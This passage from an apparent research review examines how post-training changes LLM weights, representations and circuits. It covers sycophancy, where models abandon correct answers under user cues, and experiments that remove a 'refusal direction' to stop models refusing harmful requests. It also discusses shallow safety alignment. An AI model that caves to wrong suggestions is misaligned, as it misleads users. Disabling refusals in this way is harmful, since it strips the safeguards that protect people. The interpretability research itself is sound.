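According to the paper's abstract, the distance stays below 13%, but the smallest Llama model exceeds this. The distance varies even more among the earlier releases, which are outside the main comparison. Post-training moved the weights of one Mistral release 23 times as far, in relative terms, as those of another. A typical figure for post-training in general would therefore mean little.

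For comparison, Wang measured Qwen2.5 models that had undergone continued pretraining on large amounts of code or mathematics. Their cosines with the base model ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and their relative distances from about 30% to 83%. Wang concludes that a lot of continued pretraining takes a model out of the base model's neighbourhood and that standard post-training does not. Gemma 1 doesn't fit this conclusion well, because its post-training moved the weights further than continued pretraining moved three of the four Qwen models.

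Wang also mixed the weights of the two versions in different proportions and measured how well each mixture predicted Wikipedia text. For four post-trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the mixtures never did worse than the post-trained model, and predictions improved steadily as the base model's share increased. Mixtures of a base model and its continued-pretraining version did very badly. So in those four cases, post-training seems to have modestly adjusted the base model's solution instead of replacing it with a different one.

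### Putting the base model's layers back

If the change in the weights is small, reversing most of it might make little difference. Wang replaced all the transformer layers in two post-trained models with those from their base models, but kept each model's post-trained token tables and output layer. Qwen2.5 7B then scored slightly higher on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Mistral 7B stayed within three points of its original score on three of the tests, but fell from 59.3% to 51.7% on a test of school science.

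However, these tests are a poor measure of post-training because base models already do well on them. Before the swap, post-training had left the Mistral and larger Qwen models' scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, about the same or slightly lower, so there was no gain to remove by restoring the base layers.

The results differed when the models wrote freely. On twelve prompts, Mistral with its base layers still produced coherent and factually correct text, but it tended to continue the prompt instead of following the instruction. Post-training had changed Mistral's weights by only 0.6%, less than for any other pair in the study, yet that was enough to make the difference between an assistant and a model that continues documents. Twelve prompts are a small sample, and Wang calls the test coarse, but it shows that a knowledge test can miss the behaviour that post-training is meant to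 produce.

Distance can also overstate a change, because very different weights can compute the same thing. The units inside an MLP have no natural order, so shuffling them along with the weights that connect to them doesn't change what the layer computes. When Wang did this to one layer of a Qwen model, its output stayed the same apart from rounding error, but the average cosine between the layer's MLP weights and those of the post-trained model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

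### Stretching and rotating

A distance measures the size of a change but not its form. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, studied the form by applying singular value decomposition to each weight matrix. A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The decomposition describes this as three steps: measure the input along a set of perpendicular directions, stretch or shrink each measurement by its own factor, and output the results along a second set of perpendicular directions. In symbols, W = UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input directions, Σ holds the factors, called singular values, and U holds the output directions.

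He and Cao compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two post-trained models, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. They found that post-training multiplied most singular values by nearly the same factor α, and rotated both sets of directions in nearly the same way:

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U_{\text{base}}Q)\,(\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}Q)^{\mathsf T}$$

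Q is the shared rotation. They report the same pattern in other model families and after reinforcement learning.

To test the scaling, they replaced the post-trained models' singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. The instruction-following model then solved 85.6% of GSM8K problems, up from 85.1%, but its score on a harder mathematics test fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. With singular values from a different base model, it solved nothing. Any changes post-training made to the relative sizes of the singular values therefore mattered little on these tests.

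He and Cao then undid the rotation on one side of each attention matrix. Accuracy dropped to 0% and the models wrote nonsense. When they applied the other side's rotation to both sides, the GSM8K score rose back to 84.5%. They infer that the shared rotation carries the core of what the model learned in post-training.

The experiment doesn't fully support that. Undoing the rotation on one side breaks the match between the directions a matrix reads from and those it writes to, which would ruin a model whether or not the rotation contained anything learned. Both sides also have a simpler reason to rotate together. If two directions have the same stretching factor, or singular value, rotating both sides by the same amount leaves the matrix unchanged. A matrix with more than a thousand singular values is likely to have many that are almost equal, so even a slight change to the weights can produce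 a large shared rotation. We would expect this pattern if post-training changes the weights only a little, and it doesn't identify which part of the change makes the model follow instructions.

### Weights that reinforcement learning leaves alone

Reinforcement learning seems at first to change a model much less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage. It counts preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stages left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model, DPO left more than 80% unchanged. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were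 unchanged.

The changed weights were spread over all the layers, and training only those weights was enough to reproduce the result. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs this way, the new models scored slightly higher than the originals, and every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the original run.

The difference between the two kinds of training depends largely on the data. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers it had written itself left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Training on text to which a model already assigns high probability apparently changes fewer weights, whatever the loss function.

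A weight can appear unchanged because rounding removed a small update. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each step of reinforcement learning computes a change for about 99% of the weights, but about 99% of the stored values stay the same after rounding.

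A weight's stored value changes only when the weight moves by about 1/256 of its size, or roughly 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so the change would take some 26 steps in the same direction. The training software accumulates these steps in a more precise copy of the weights, but many never add up to enough to change the stored value. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which training entirely in a more precise format made this effect disappear.

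Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the changed weights again with a method suited to bfloat16. Reinforcement learning had left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 19%. When they raised the learning rate so that each step was larger, most of the apparent stability, which they call a surface artifact, vanished. They don't think rounding fully explains it, because small steps in a consistent direction would eventually show up. They argue that training also favours certain weights in each base model. Across five models trained from the same starting point on different data, the overlap between the changed weights in one layer was about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance.

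*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes two reinforcement learning runs made to the same layer were nearly at right angles to each other. The runs may have changed many of the same weights, but in unrelated patterns, so the overlap doesn't show that they learned the same thing.

Zhu and colleagues also disagree with He and Cao about singular values, finding that reinforcement learning preserves them and supervised fine-tuning distorts them. He and Cao report that the values scale almost uniformly after both. The two groups used different models and measures, so it's unclear how general either result is.

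Changes lost to rounding have no effect in the released model, so all of its new behaviour comes from the minority of weights that did change. But a fifth of an 8-billion-weight model is still 1.6 billion weights, and training also made smaller changes to other weights that were lost mainly because of the number format.

### Simple changes that would do the same job

Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, restrict the form of the change in advance. Instead of adjusting every entry of a matrix W, developers freeze it and train two narrow matrices whose product they add to it:

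$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The number of columns in B is the rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman in which rank-1 adapters could match full training in reinforcement learning.

Ordinary post-training does not make low-rank changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Wang tried to store the changes in three Qwen2.5 models as low-rank products with an error of at most 5%. In all but one of 88 layers, this took more space than storing the whole layer.

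These findings are compatible because many different changes to the weights can produce the same score. Ordinary training makes a complicated change, but training an adapter can find a much simpler one that works nearly as well. Task complexity depends on the shortest program that works, so only the simpler change is relevant to it. The complicated change is relevant to what happened inside a particular released model.

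Delta compression starts with the full change in the weights and tries to shrink it. Liu and colleagues, whose work Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, reduced the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight with little loss in performance. For SmolLM3, that would still come to 3 billion bits, while the whole GSM8K training set takes up about 30 million. Anyone who has the base model can reproduce the fine-tuning from the data and the training script, so the change can't add more information than those two contain. One bit per weight would therefore overstate the information in the change about a hundredfold.

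### From a small size to a small effect

Supporters of the surface view tend to argue that a change must be superficial if it adds only a few hundred bytes or shifts the weights by 1%. Their critics can reply that post-training must be deep because it alters nearly every weight matrix. Both arguments work only if the size of a change determines how much it affects the model's behaviour.

A change that takes few bits to describe can still have a broad effect on behavior. Adding the word "not" to a law takes three letters and can reverse every judgment under it. An instruction to answer all questions as a dishonest salesman would is a single sentence, yet it could affect answers on any subject. Selecting a character takes few bits if the model already represents that character, and the character then influences everything the model writes. A short description does limit how much new knowledge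 the change can supply, at least when no further training takes place.

A small change to the weights can have a large effect if it is in the right direction. Suppose an output depends on n weights, and moving any one of them by a tiny amount δ shifts the output by gδ, up or down. If each weight moves by δ in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel and the total is about gδ√n. If training moves each weight by δ in the direction that helps, the total is gδn. The distance is the same in both cases, but the second total is larger by a factor of √n, which is about 84,000 for a model with 7 billion weights. This estimate ignores interactions between weights, but it explains how training can change a model's behaviour with adjustments that would have little effect if they were random.

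Small effects can also build up as a model writes, because slight shifts in the probability of each token multiply over a long answer.

The critics' inference has the same flaw. A change to nearly every weight matrix doesn't show that post-training reorganised the network, since ordinary training can adjust all the weights even when changing a few would be enough. The shuffled layer is the extreme case, because its weights move a long way without affecting what the model does. To find out how much a change affects the model, researchers have to test the model's behaviour, or intervene in its activations and observe the effect.

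Size affects how easily someone can reach or undo a behaviour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying task complexity to harmful tasks before a developer releases a model's weights. If the weights barely shorten the program someone would need for such a task, releasing them adds little danger. But if a few hundred bytes can make the released model help with the task, its refusals offer little protection, however many weights the developer changed to create them.

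## Where the change sits in layers, representations and circuits

Disabling parts of a network can show which ones a skill depends on. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each family, they tested the base model and three post-trained versions: one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and one trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

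The researchers removed a layer by setting all its attention and MLP weights to zero, so it added nothing to the running list of numbers for each token. They then tested the model on school and competition mathematics problems.

A few layers were critical to mathematics. In the Qwen models it was mainly layer 23, and in the Llama models it was layers 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer cut accuracy in mathematics by 60% to 80%. The same layers were critical in all four versions and at every level of difficulty. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drop from removing any layer was only 10% to 30%. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23, so the drop in mathematics wasn't simply a loss of fluency.

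If post-training had created new mechanisms for mathematics, other layers should have become critical. None did, which supports the view that pretraining establishes the structure. But each layer in these models contains a couple of hundred million weights, so post-training could change much of what layer 23 does while leaving the model just as dependent on it, and this test would not detect the change.

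Answer length may also explain part of the contrast with factual recall. Suppose that removing a layer gives each token a 1% chance of containing an error that ruins the answer. A five-token answer would avoid such an error 95% of the time, but a 150-token solution would avoid one only 22% of the time. The test with longer answers is therefore more sensitive to damage, although this doesn't explain why layer 23 matters more than its neighbours.

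Nepal and colleagues also tentatively suggest that the critical layers relate different kinds of token to each other, such as numbers and operators. They grouped tokens by the similarity of their activations, and the groups differed most from those in the first layer at around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama. They call the analysis exploratory, and it used a single prompt of 14 solved problems.

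### What transfers from a base model to its post-trained version

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of each base model with those of two post-trained versions, the developer's finished one and one that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They studied knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence, and for the first three they tested whether something taken from the base model still worked in the post-trained one.

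For knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model had to label each one true or false. They copied single activations from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one, and recorded how far this moved the answer towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the model draws on the fact. For Llama, the maps of the base and post-trained models had correlations of at least 0.979 on all seven sets of statements, including one drawn from the fine-tuning data itself. (Du and colleagues set everything in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so small differences don't show.)

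They then copied activations between the two models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old way of representing a fact and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

The truthfulness direction in a model's activation space is its average activation over true statements minus its average over false ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the post-trained Llama model about as well as the post-trained model's own probe, with accuracy within four percentage points on all six sets of statements. Adding or subtracting the direction can also flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On statements about cities, the base model's direction produced 90% of the greatest possible shift in the post-trained model, compared with 88% for the post-trained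 model's own direction.

The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Removing it from a model's activations should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of Llama's answers that began with a refusal. The fine-tuned model is Tülu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute trained from the same base model that Meta used for its finished version.

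| Model and test | Untouched | With its own direction | With the Tülu 3 SFT direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, harmful prompts, direction removed | 99 | 79 | same as own | 99 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, harmless prompts, direction added | 1 | 100 | same as own | 85 |
| Meta's finished version, harmful prompts, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |
| Meta's finished version, harmless prompts, direction added | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

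Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's version has "limited forward transferability". The base model's direction had almost no effect in Meta's model. The 85% result is an exception, because in that case the base model's direction was enough to make the fine-tuned model refuse harmless requests. The Tülu 3 direction also worked surprisingly well in Meta's model, given that the two groups trained separately. Similar safety data may push different models towards a similar mechanism.

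The base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in such a model may mostly capture the topic and only partly capture refusal. The low similarity might then mean that post-training built a new link between recognising harm and refusing, rather than moved an existing mechanism. The training method also affects the circuits that carry refusals.

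Post-trained models assign probabilities with a different degree of confidence from their base models, but Du and colleagues found no relevant internal difference that they could transfer between them. One candidate cause is "entropy neurons", units in the last MLP that make the whole set of next-token probabilities flatter or more peaked without changing which token comes first. The researchers used the weights to identify ten in each model, and found that the base and post-trained models had largely the same ones, with similar properties. So a new set of entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence, though the existing ones might respond differently to the same prompt after post-training.

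### The heads that make a model give way

Researchers had suspected for some time that training works around existing mechanisms. In 2024, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning on artificial tasks as learning a thin wrapper around the model's existing capabilities. Lee and colleagues reported in the same year that DPO made a model less toxic through many small adjustments that bypassed the directions that promote toxic text without removing them. Both studies compared models before and after training, while Gupta and colleagues followed one mechanism from the base model through the successive stages of post-training.

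They call it caving when a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer because the prompt points to a wrong one. They used four kinds of cue:

- a suggestion from the user
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an earlier example in the prompt that gives the same question with the wrong answer

The four cues seem to act through many of the same attention heads, which suggests that they are not four separate biases. The researchers used activation patching to reset one head at a time to its output without the cue, and ranked the heads by how many switched answers this reversed. Resetting the top eight together reversed 69% of switches in Gemma 2 9B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. When the researchers left one cue out of the ranking, resetting the top eight still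 reversed between 60% and 98% of the switches that cue caused. The mechanism was more spread out in Qwen2.5 14B, where resetting eight heads reversed only 44% of switches.

Gupta and colleagues describe two kinds of attention head. "Readers" attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and "writers" attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer. Readers plausibly pass information about the letter to writers, but this is still uncertain because the researchers tested it in only one small model, where the writers also passed on the effects of randomly chosen heads.

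To test whether post-training had created the behaviour in these heads, the researchers restored the base model's query weights, which help determine which parts of the text a head draws on, and its output weights, which determine what the head adds to the running list. With these weights restored in three readers and three writers, the Tülu 3 SFT model followed the cue on 81% to 82% of the test questions, compared with 80% before. Copying weights can change this behaviour. When the researchers copied the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base model, the base model's rate rose from 21% to 90%.

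So the difference between the two models isn't in the query and output weights of these six heads. It could still be in the input to the copied heads, which comes from the layers below them, and those layers remained post-trained.

### Why a chat template misleads

Gupta and colleagues show that the usual comparison between base and post-trained models is misleading. It makes base models seem to lack this mechanism, because they hardly cave. But researchers tend to give both models the prompt in a chat template, whose special tokens mean little to a base model. In that format, four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

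The table shows how often each model caved, counting only questions that both the base and post-trained models answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Base, chat template | Post-trained, chat template | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 62.2% | 69.9% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% | 37.3% | 70.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 47.5% | 75.1% | 58.4% |
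| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% | 77.4% | 33.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9% | 14.5% | 50.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 7.8% |

In plain text, which both versions can process, the base version of Llama caves more often than the post-trained one, although with the chat template, post-training seems to have taught Llama to cave. Post-training reduced caving significantly in four of the six models and raised it only in OLMo 2. That increase was not significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

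The same problem can affect any comparison in which a base model reads a prompt made for a chat model. A behaviour may appear to come from post-training when the base model already had it but couldn't show it in that format. Plain text isn't perfectly neutral either, since developers don't tune their models to work that way, but it at least lets both models answer the questions.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

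A small amount of ordinary assistant training can make the heads active in a chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. After 50 training steps, it chose the suggested wrong option on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of questions. The full Tülu 3 SFT model, trained on 939,344 examples, did so on 80%. Resetting the eight heads found earlier in Meta's finished model undid 54% to 73% of the briefly trained model's switches, which shows that the brief training had largely activated the same heads.

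The content of the examples mattered little. Training on 200 coding examples raised the rate to between 81% and 91%, though the eight heads explained less of it. Neither case involved rewarding agreement with the user. These results suggest that some sycophancy may come simply from teaching a model to act as an assistant, whereas a common explanation is that human raters prefer to hear that they are right.

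Part of the effect appears without even that much training. Gupta and colleagues left the base model's weights unchanged and put eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before each question. The model answered 41 questions correctly both with and without chat roles in those exchanges. Of these, it caved on 46% with the roles and on none when the same text appeared as plain questions and answers. The comparison wasn't planned in advance. The result fits the idea that a base model has already learned something about how an assistant behaves, though the experiment doesn't test for a persona directly.

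Adding a single direction to the base model's activations at one early layer had a similar effect. The researchers calculated this direction as the average difference between the SFT model's activations and the base model's at the last token of prompts without a cue. With the direction added, the base model followed the cue on 87% of new test prompts, compared with 78% for the SFT model and about 18% for the base model with a random direction added.

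Training on the 200 examples didn't teach the models everything that full fine-tuning does. Without a cue, the briefly trained models answered only 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, against 73% for the SFT model. The high rates also don't measure how often a model caves on questions in general, because the test used questions on which Meta's finished model had caved. However, on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the briefly trained model was about as sensitive to cues as the full SFT model.

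### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues also found that the last stage of post-training makes models more susceptible. They define susceptibility as how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, so it includes shifts too small to change the answer. They compared DPO checkpoints with the reinforcement learning checkpoints that followed them, for two sizes of Tülu 3 and three of OLMo 2. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

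The exception was the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3, but reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-weight model, so this result is weak evidence about large models. The outcome also varied between post-training recipes. Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B was considerably less susceptible than the final Tülu 3 model built from the same base.

To find the cause of the increase, they swapped attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention pattern is the set of numbers that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. They ran one checkpoint with the patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers just below the readers. Everything else in the network kept its own weights. They report the result as a fraction:

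$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

S_own is the checkpoint's normal susceptibility, S_donor is that of the checkpoint supplying the patterns, and S_swapped is the result after the swap.

Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 20 percentage points in the DPO checkpoint and by 30 points in the final one. If the increase in the DPO checkpoint reaches 27 points with the final checkpoint's attention patterns, the swap has closed 7 points of the 10-point gap, so M is 70%. In the other direction, if the increase in the final checkpoint falls from 30 points to 24 with the DPO checkpoint's patterns, M is 60%. An M of zero would mean that the swap had no effect, and a negative M would mean that it moved the checkpoint further from the one that supplied the patterns.

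In the real experiment, with suggested answers as the cue, M was 72% and 73% in the two directions for Tülu 3 8B, and 61% and 62% for OLMo 2 7B. The models still gave the right answers without the cue, so the swap hadn't merely damaged them.

Most of the increase in susceptibility therefore occurs through a change in where these layers attend. The evidence is strong because the intervention was done in both directions and has no adjustable settings. But the fractions are imprecise. The checkpoints differed by only about 6 to 8 points, so a one-point error in the result would shift M by more than a tenth. The test sets were also small, with 57 questions for Tülu 3 and 54 for OLMo 2.

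The swap also doesn't show that reinforcement learning changed the weights in those six layers. Attention patterns depend on the activations a layer receives, which any earlier layer could have changed. When the researchers swapped only the queries, they moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo 2 and 46% to 50% in Tülu 3, but queries are also calculated from those activations.

These six layers already affected susceptibility before post-training. In the base models, the researchers scaled the layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal level. Susceptibility in the Llama base model rose at every step, from 5 to 23 points. In OLMo 2, it rose from 2 to 34 points, then dipped slightly at the highest setting.

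### The tests that failed

Gupta and colleagues set pass or fail rules for many of their experiments in advance and reported several failures. They recorded the rules in their project log, so outsiders can't confirm the dates. One failure was in a second version of the attention experiment, in which they multiplied a checkpoint's attention to the cue by a constant until its readers attended to the suggested letter as often as the other checkpoint's readers did.

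| Rule set in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping the middle layers moves over twice as much of the difference as the strongest control | Not met in Tülu 3, where two random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% |
| Matching the readers' attention moves at least 60% of the difference in all four comparisons | One comparison reached only 51% |
| With two new kinds of cue, the control swaps all move less than 30% | One moved 47% |
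| On the four published cues, reader attention clearly rises after reinforcement learning | The rise in Tülu 3 was too small to count |
| Resetting the heads reverses half of the cases in which a model retracts an answer after a challenge | Met in Gemma 2 2B (75%), but not in Llama 3.1 8B (44%) |

The first failure is the most serious because it casts doubt on the claim that the six middle layers are special. Both random sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer. The researchers then drew twenty new random sets for each model family, avoiding the middle, reader and writer layers, and all of them moved less than 30% of the difference. This makes it much more likely that the effect runs through the layers they avoided. But they had noticed layer 17's role on the same questions, so the explanation needs a test on new ones. In Tülu 3, layer 17 moved 64% to 68% of the difference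 on its own and 88% to 89% together with the six middle layers. The shares for separate parts can't be added because each measures what one part can do by itself.

The heads had only a weak effect outside multiple choice. In a test with open trivia questions, the user stated a wrong belief before the model answered. Gemma 2 2B then failed to give the correct answer to 154 of the 218 questions it could otherwise answer. Resetting the heads restored 15.6% of those answers, compared with at most 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, resetting the heads restored 4 of 56 answers, one more than the best random set.

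The experiments are good evidence that post-training changes when and how strongly a model uses one existing mechanism. But that mechanism is largely involved in picking a lettered option, so most sycophancy in conversation probably depends on other parts of the network.

### Features that only the chat model has

Attention heads are units that the designers built into the network. Researchers can also compare models by the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in their activations. The difficulty is matching a feature in the base model with the same feature in the chat model. A "crosscoder" is a version of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both. It approximates the two models' activations on the same text as

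$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here f_j is the activation of feature j, which is the same for both models, and d_j is the feature's direction, which each model has its own version of. If the base model's direction has near-zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers at first thought such features were concepts that post-training had introduced.

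In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many of the features that seemed new in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B were artefacts. The original crosscoder method keeps few features active by adding a penalty proportional to the lengths of their directions. If a feature has true strength a in a model and the crosscoder minimises (a − d)² + λd, where d is the length it assigns and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best length is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 in the chat model gets a length of 1.5. If the same feature has strength 0.4 in the base model, it gets a length of zero there, so it looks new even though post-training only made it stronger.

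The method can also split one concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, since the penalty is the same as for a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. They tested each supposedly chat-only feature by measuring how well it could explain the base model's activations, and most of those from the original method failed.

They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features directly, without the penalty on length. This largely removed both problems, and the crosscoder still found features specific to the chat model. Some respond to false information or to personal questions about the model. Several relate to refusal, each responding most strongly to different triggers, and others depend on chat template tokens.

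Post-training evidently adds some concepts, roughly the ones one would expect an assistant to need. The features also brought the base model's predictions measurably closer to the chat model's. But these results cover one layer of one small model, and a count of new features would depend heavily on how researchers train the crosscoder.

### Features after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning

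Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B base models with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers.

The larger model's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with supervised fine-tuning and to 71.4% with reinforcement learning. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with supervised fine-tuning but only to 76.1% with reinforcement learning.

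The features changed in much the same way. The base model shared most of its features with the trained model after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning added many features that were almost exclusive to the trained model, and nearly eliminated some of the base model's. Reinforcement learning caused few changes of either kind. The 50 most distinctive features of the supervised model were largely in place early in training, while those of the reinforcement learning model kept changing until near the end.

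Shi and colleagues varied more than the training method, so their experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions written by a larger Qwen model and a learning rate 50 times higher. The new features might reflect patterns in the larger model's solutions or the higher learning rate. The earlier finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers leaves most weights unchanged also suggests that the source of the text matters a great deal. The crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. Since this applied to both kinds of training, it probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, but it may have exaggerated it.

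Shi and colleagues then looked for the features behind the broader gains from reinforcement learning. From five general tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and found the features whose activity had risen most. They kept those that appeared in all five tests, which left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these off in the trained models made 14% to 46% of the right answers wrong, depending on the test. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers. The features also worked on two tests that had not been used to choose them.

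This suggests that the base model already had much of the knowledge and wasn't using it. But the selection of questions weakens the result. If a base model got every question in a set wrong, almost any disturbance that changes its answers will make some of them right, and a random guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time. Likewise, a disturbance can only lower the score of a model that got every question right. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the selection of questions.

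### Two runs of the same training

Most of these comparisons rest on one base model and one trained descendant. If a developer repeated the training with a different random seed, the result would also differ somewhat from the first. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who retrained only the output layer.)

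They used sparse autoencoders to find features in layers 14 and 22 of Qwen3-1.7B. Across 500 texts, they recorded which features in the two layers were active together and listed the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share of all links in their two lists that appear in only one. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no links in common.

| Training | Distance between two runs | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two runs are from each other |
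|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO), 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly moved the model further than chance variation between runs, and the same happened in Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, the distance between two fine-tuned models was more than half their distance from the base. After reinforcement learning, the model was no further from its base than from a second run of the same training. Someone who compared the base with only one trained model would have found a distance of about 0.036 and might well have reported it as an effect of reinforcement learning.

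The model did get better at its task, so the training had an effect, but this measure couldn't separate the change from the noise. The training was also much lighter than a commercial developer's.

Repeating the training a few times gives only limited certainty. If training changed the links no more than a rerun does, the base model and the four trained models would each be equally likely to be the odd one out. The base would then stand apart by luck as often as one time in five, however large the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore rely more on the size of the effect and on its repetition in a second model. They also compared four supervised runs with four DPO runs of equal length, and every supervised run had moved further from the base than every DPO run.

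The links were concentrated on a small number of features in both the base model and the model trained by reinforcement learning, so this concentration should not be mistaken for an effect of that training. In the base model, 1% of the active features in the later layer received 42.7% of the total weight. Rebuilding the links on a different type of processor also shifted them by about as much as a new training run did.

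Shi and colleagues report no repeat runs, so part of the difference they found between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, though it appeared in several models. Chance could also have affected the increase in susceptibility that Gupta and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, because they had one released checkpoint for each stage and size. But the increase appeared in four of the five pairs of checkpoints, from two separate recipes, so chance is unlikely to explain the general trend. It is less clear whether most of the increase would go through the same six layers if the Tülu 3 recipe were run again.

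## Whether safety training reaches beyond the first words of a refusal

Researchers who compare a chat model with its base model one token at a time find that the two differ mostly in how they begin an answer to a harmful request. This makes safety training look shallower than Du and colleagues' results might suggest, since they found that post-training alters the refusal direction far more than the representations of knowledge and truth.

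*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment. Safety training is shallow in this sense if it changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, which is enough to produce a basic refusal. The evidence comes from Llama 2 and Gemma models with 7 billion weights, so it describes the chat models of that time.

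### Refusals that a base model can finish

Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% of its refusals with "I am unable".

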